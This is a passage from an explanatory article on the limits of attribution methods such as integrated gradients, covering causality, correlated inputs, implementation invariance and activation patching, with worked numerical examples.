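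Even with a graph of the inputs, an attribution also cannot show that a feature causes the thing the network predicts. In this experiment, changing a gene's activity could change the network's prediction of exposure, but not whether somebody had exposed the cell.

When the researchers deliberately damaged the graph, missing and reversed arrows harmed the results, while extra arrows did almost no harm. They describe their method as "true to the data rather than to the model" and advise against using it to debug a network. An analyst looking for a shortcut, such as the name "charles" in questions, should use the ordinary method because the aim is to find out what the network itself uses.

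Dependent inputs are a problem even when the question isn't causal. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, swapping their roles in a network doesn't change its predictions on any case. Yet the swap changes the attributions for A's probability at $(1, 1)$. In the original network $x_2$ gets the larger attribution, 0.237 against 0.135, and in the swapped network $x_1$ does. Each set of attributions is correct for its own network, and we can't use the data to choose between the networks.

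*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) generalizes this example. If equally good models differ in which of two features they rely on more, no ranking can match every model, stay the same across models and also place one feature above the other. The paper proposes averaging attributions over many models, which here gives each feature 0.186. The average is stable but leaves the two features tied, which is probably the right result for strongly correlated inputs.

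Researchers can establish what caused an outcome only with an experiment that changes the suspected cause in the world, or with a causal analysis that states its assumptions. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which analysts rarely state. Running the network on a changed input is also an experiment, but it tests only how the input affects the network's output.

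### Inputs and mechanism

Finally, an attribution lists the parts of the input that moved the output but leaves out the computation between them, so it is not the model's reason for its choice, though it can look like one. The network that treated "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question could have memorized that name, or it could respond to any first name near the start of a question. The attribution to "charles" would be compatible with either.

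Implementation invariance guarantees this blindness, since it rules out any difference in the attributions that comes only from a network's inner workings. In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with these two networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(h), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(k), \quad k = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

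The first network computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1$, and the second computes $k = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$. These inner values can differ, as they do at $(0.5, 0)$, where $h$ is −0.5 and $k$ is 0. The networks' outputs are always equal, though, so integrated gradients gives both the same attributions. At the input $(3, 1)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, it gives 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$.

Someone who asks how a network reached its answer wants to know the logic it used. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address this.

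Answering that question requires changing the network's internal activity directly. If we add 0.3 to the inner value at $(0.5, 0)$, the first network still outputs 0, because $h$ only rises to −0.2, while the second outputs 0.3. This distinguishes the two networks even though they give the same output for every input. In a language model, researchers can use activation patching, which replaces a component's activity with its activity on a different prompt, and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

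Integrated gradients can help researchers choose which components to test. Franco and colleagues, for example, used it to trace circuits through attention heads. The attributions then apply to internal components instead of words, but only experiments on later parts of the network can show how those parts use the components.
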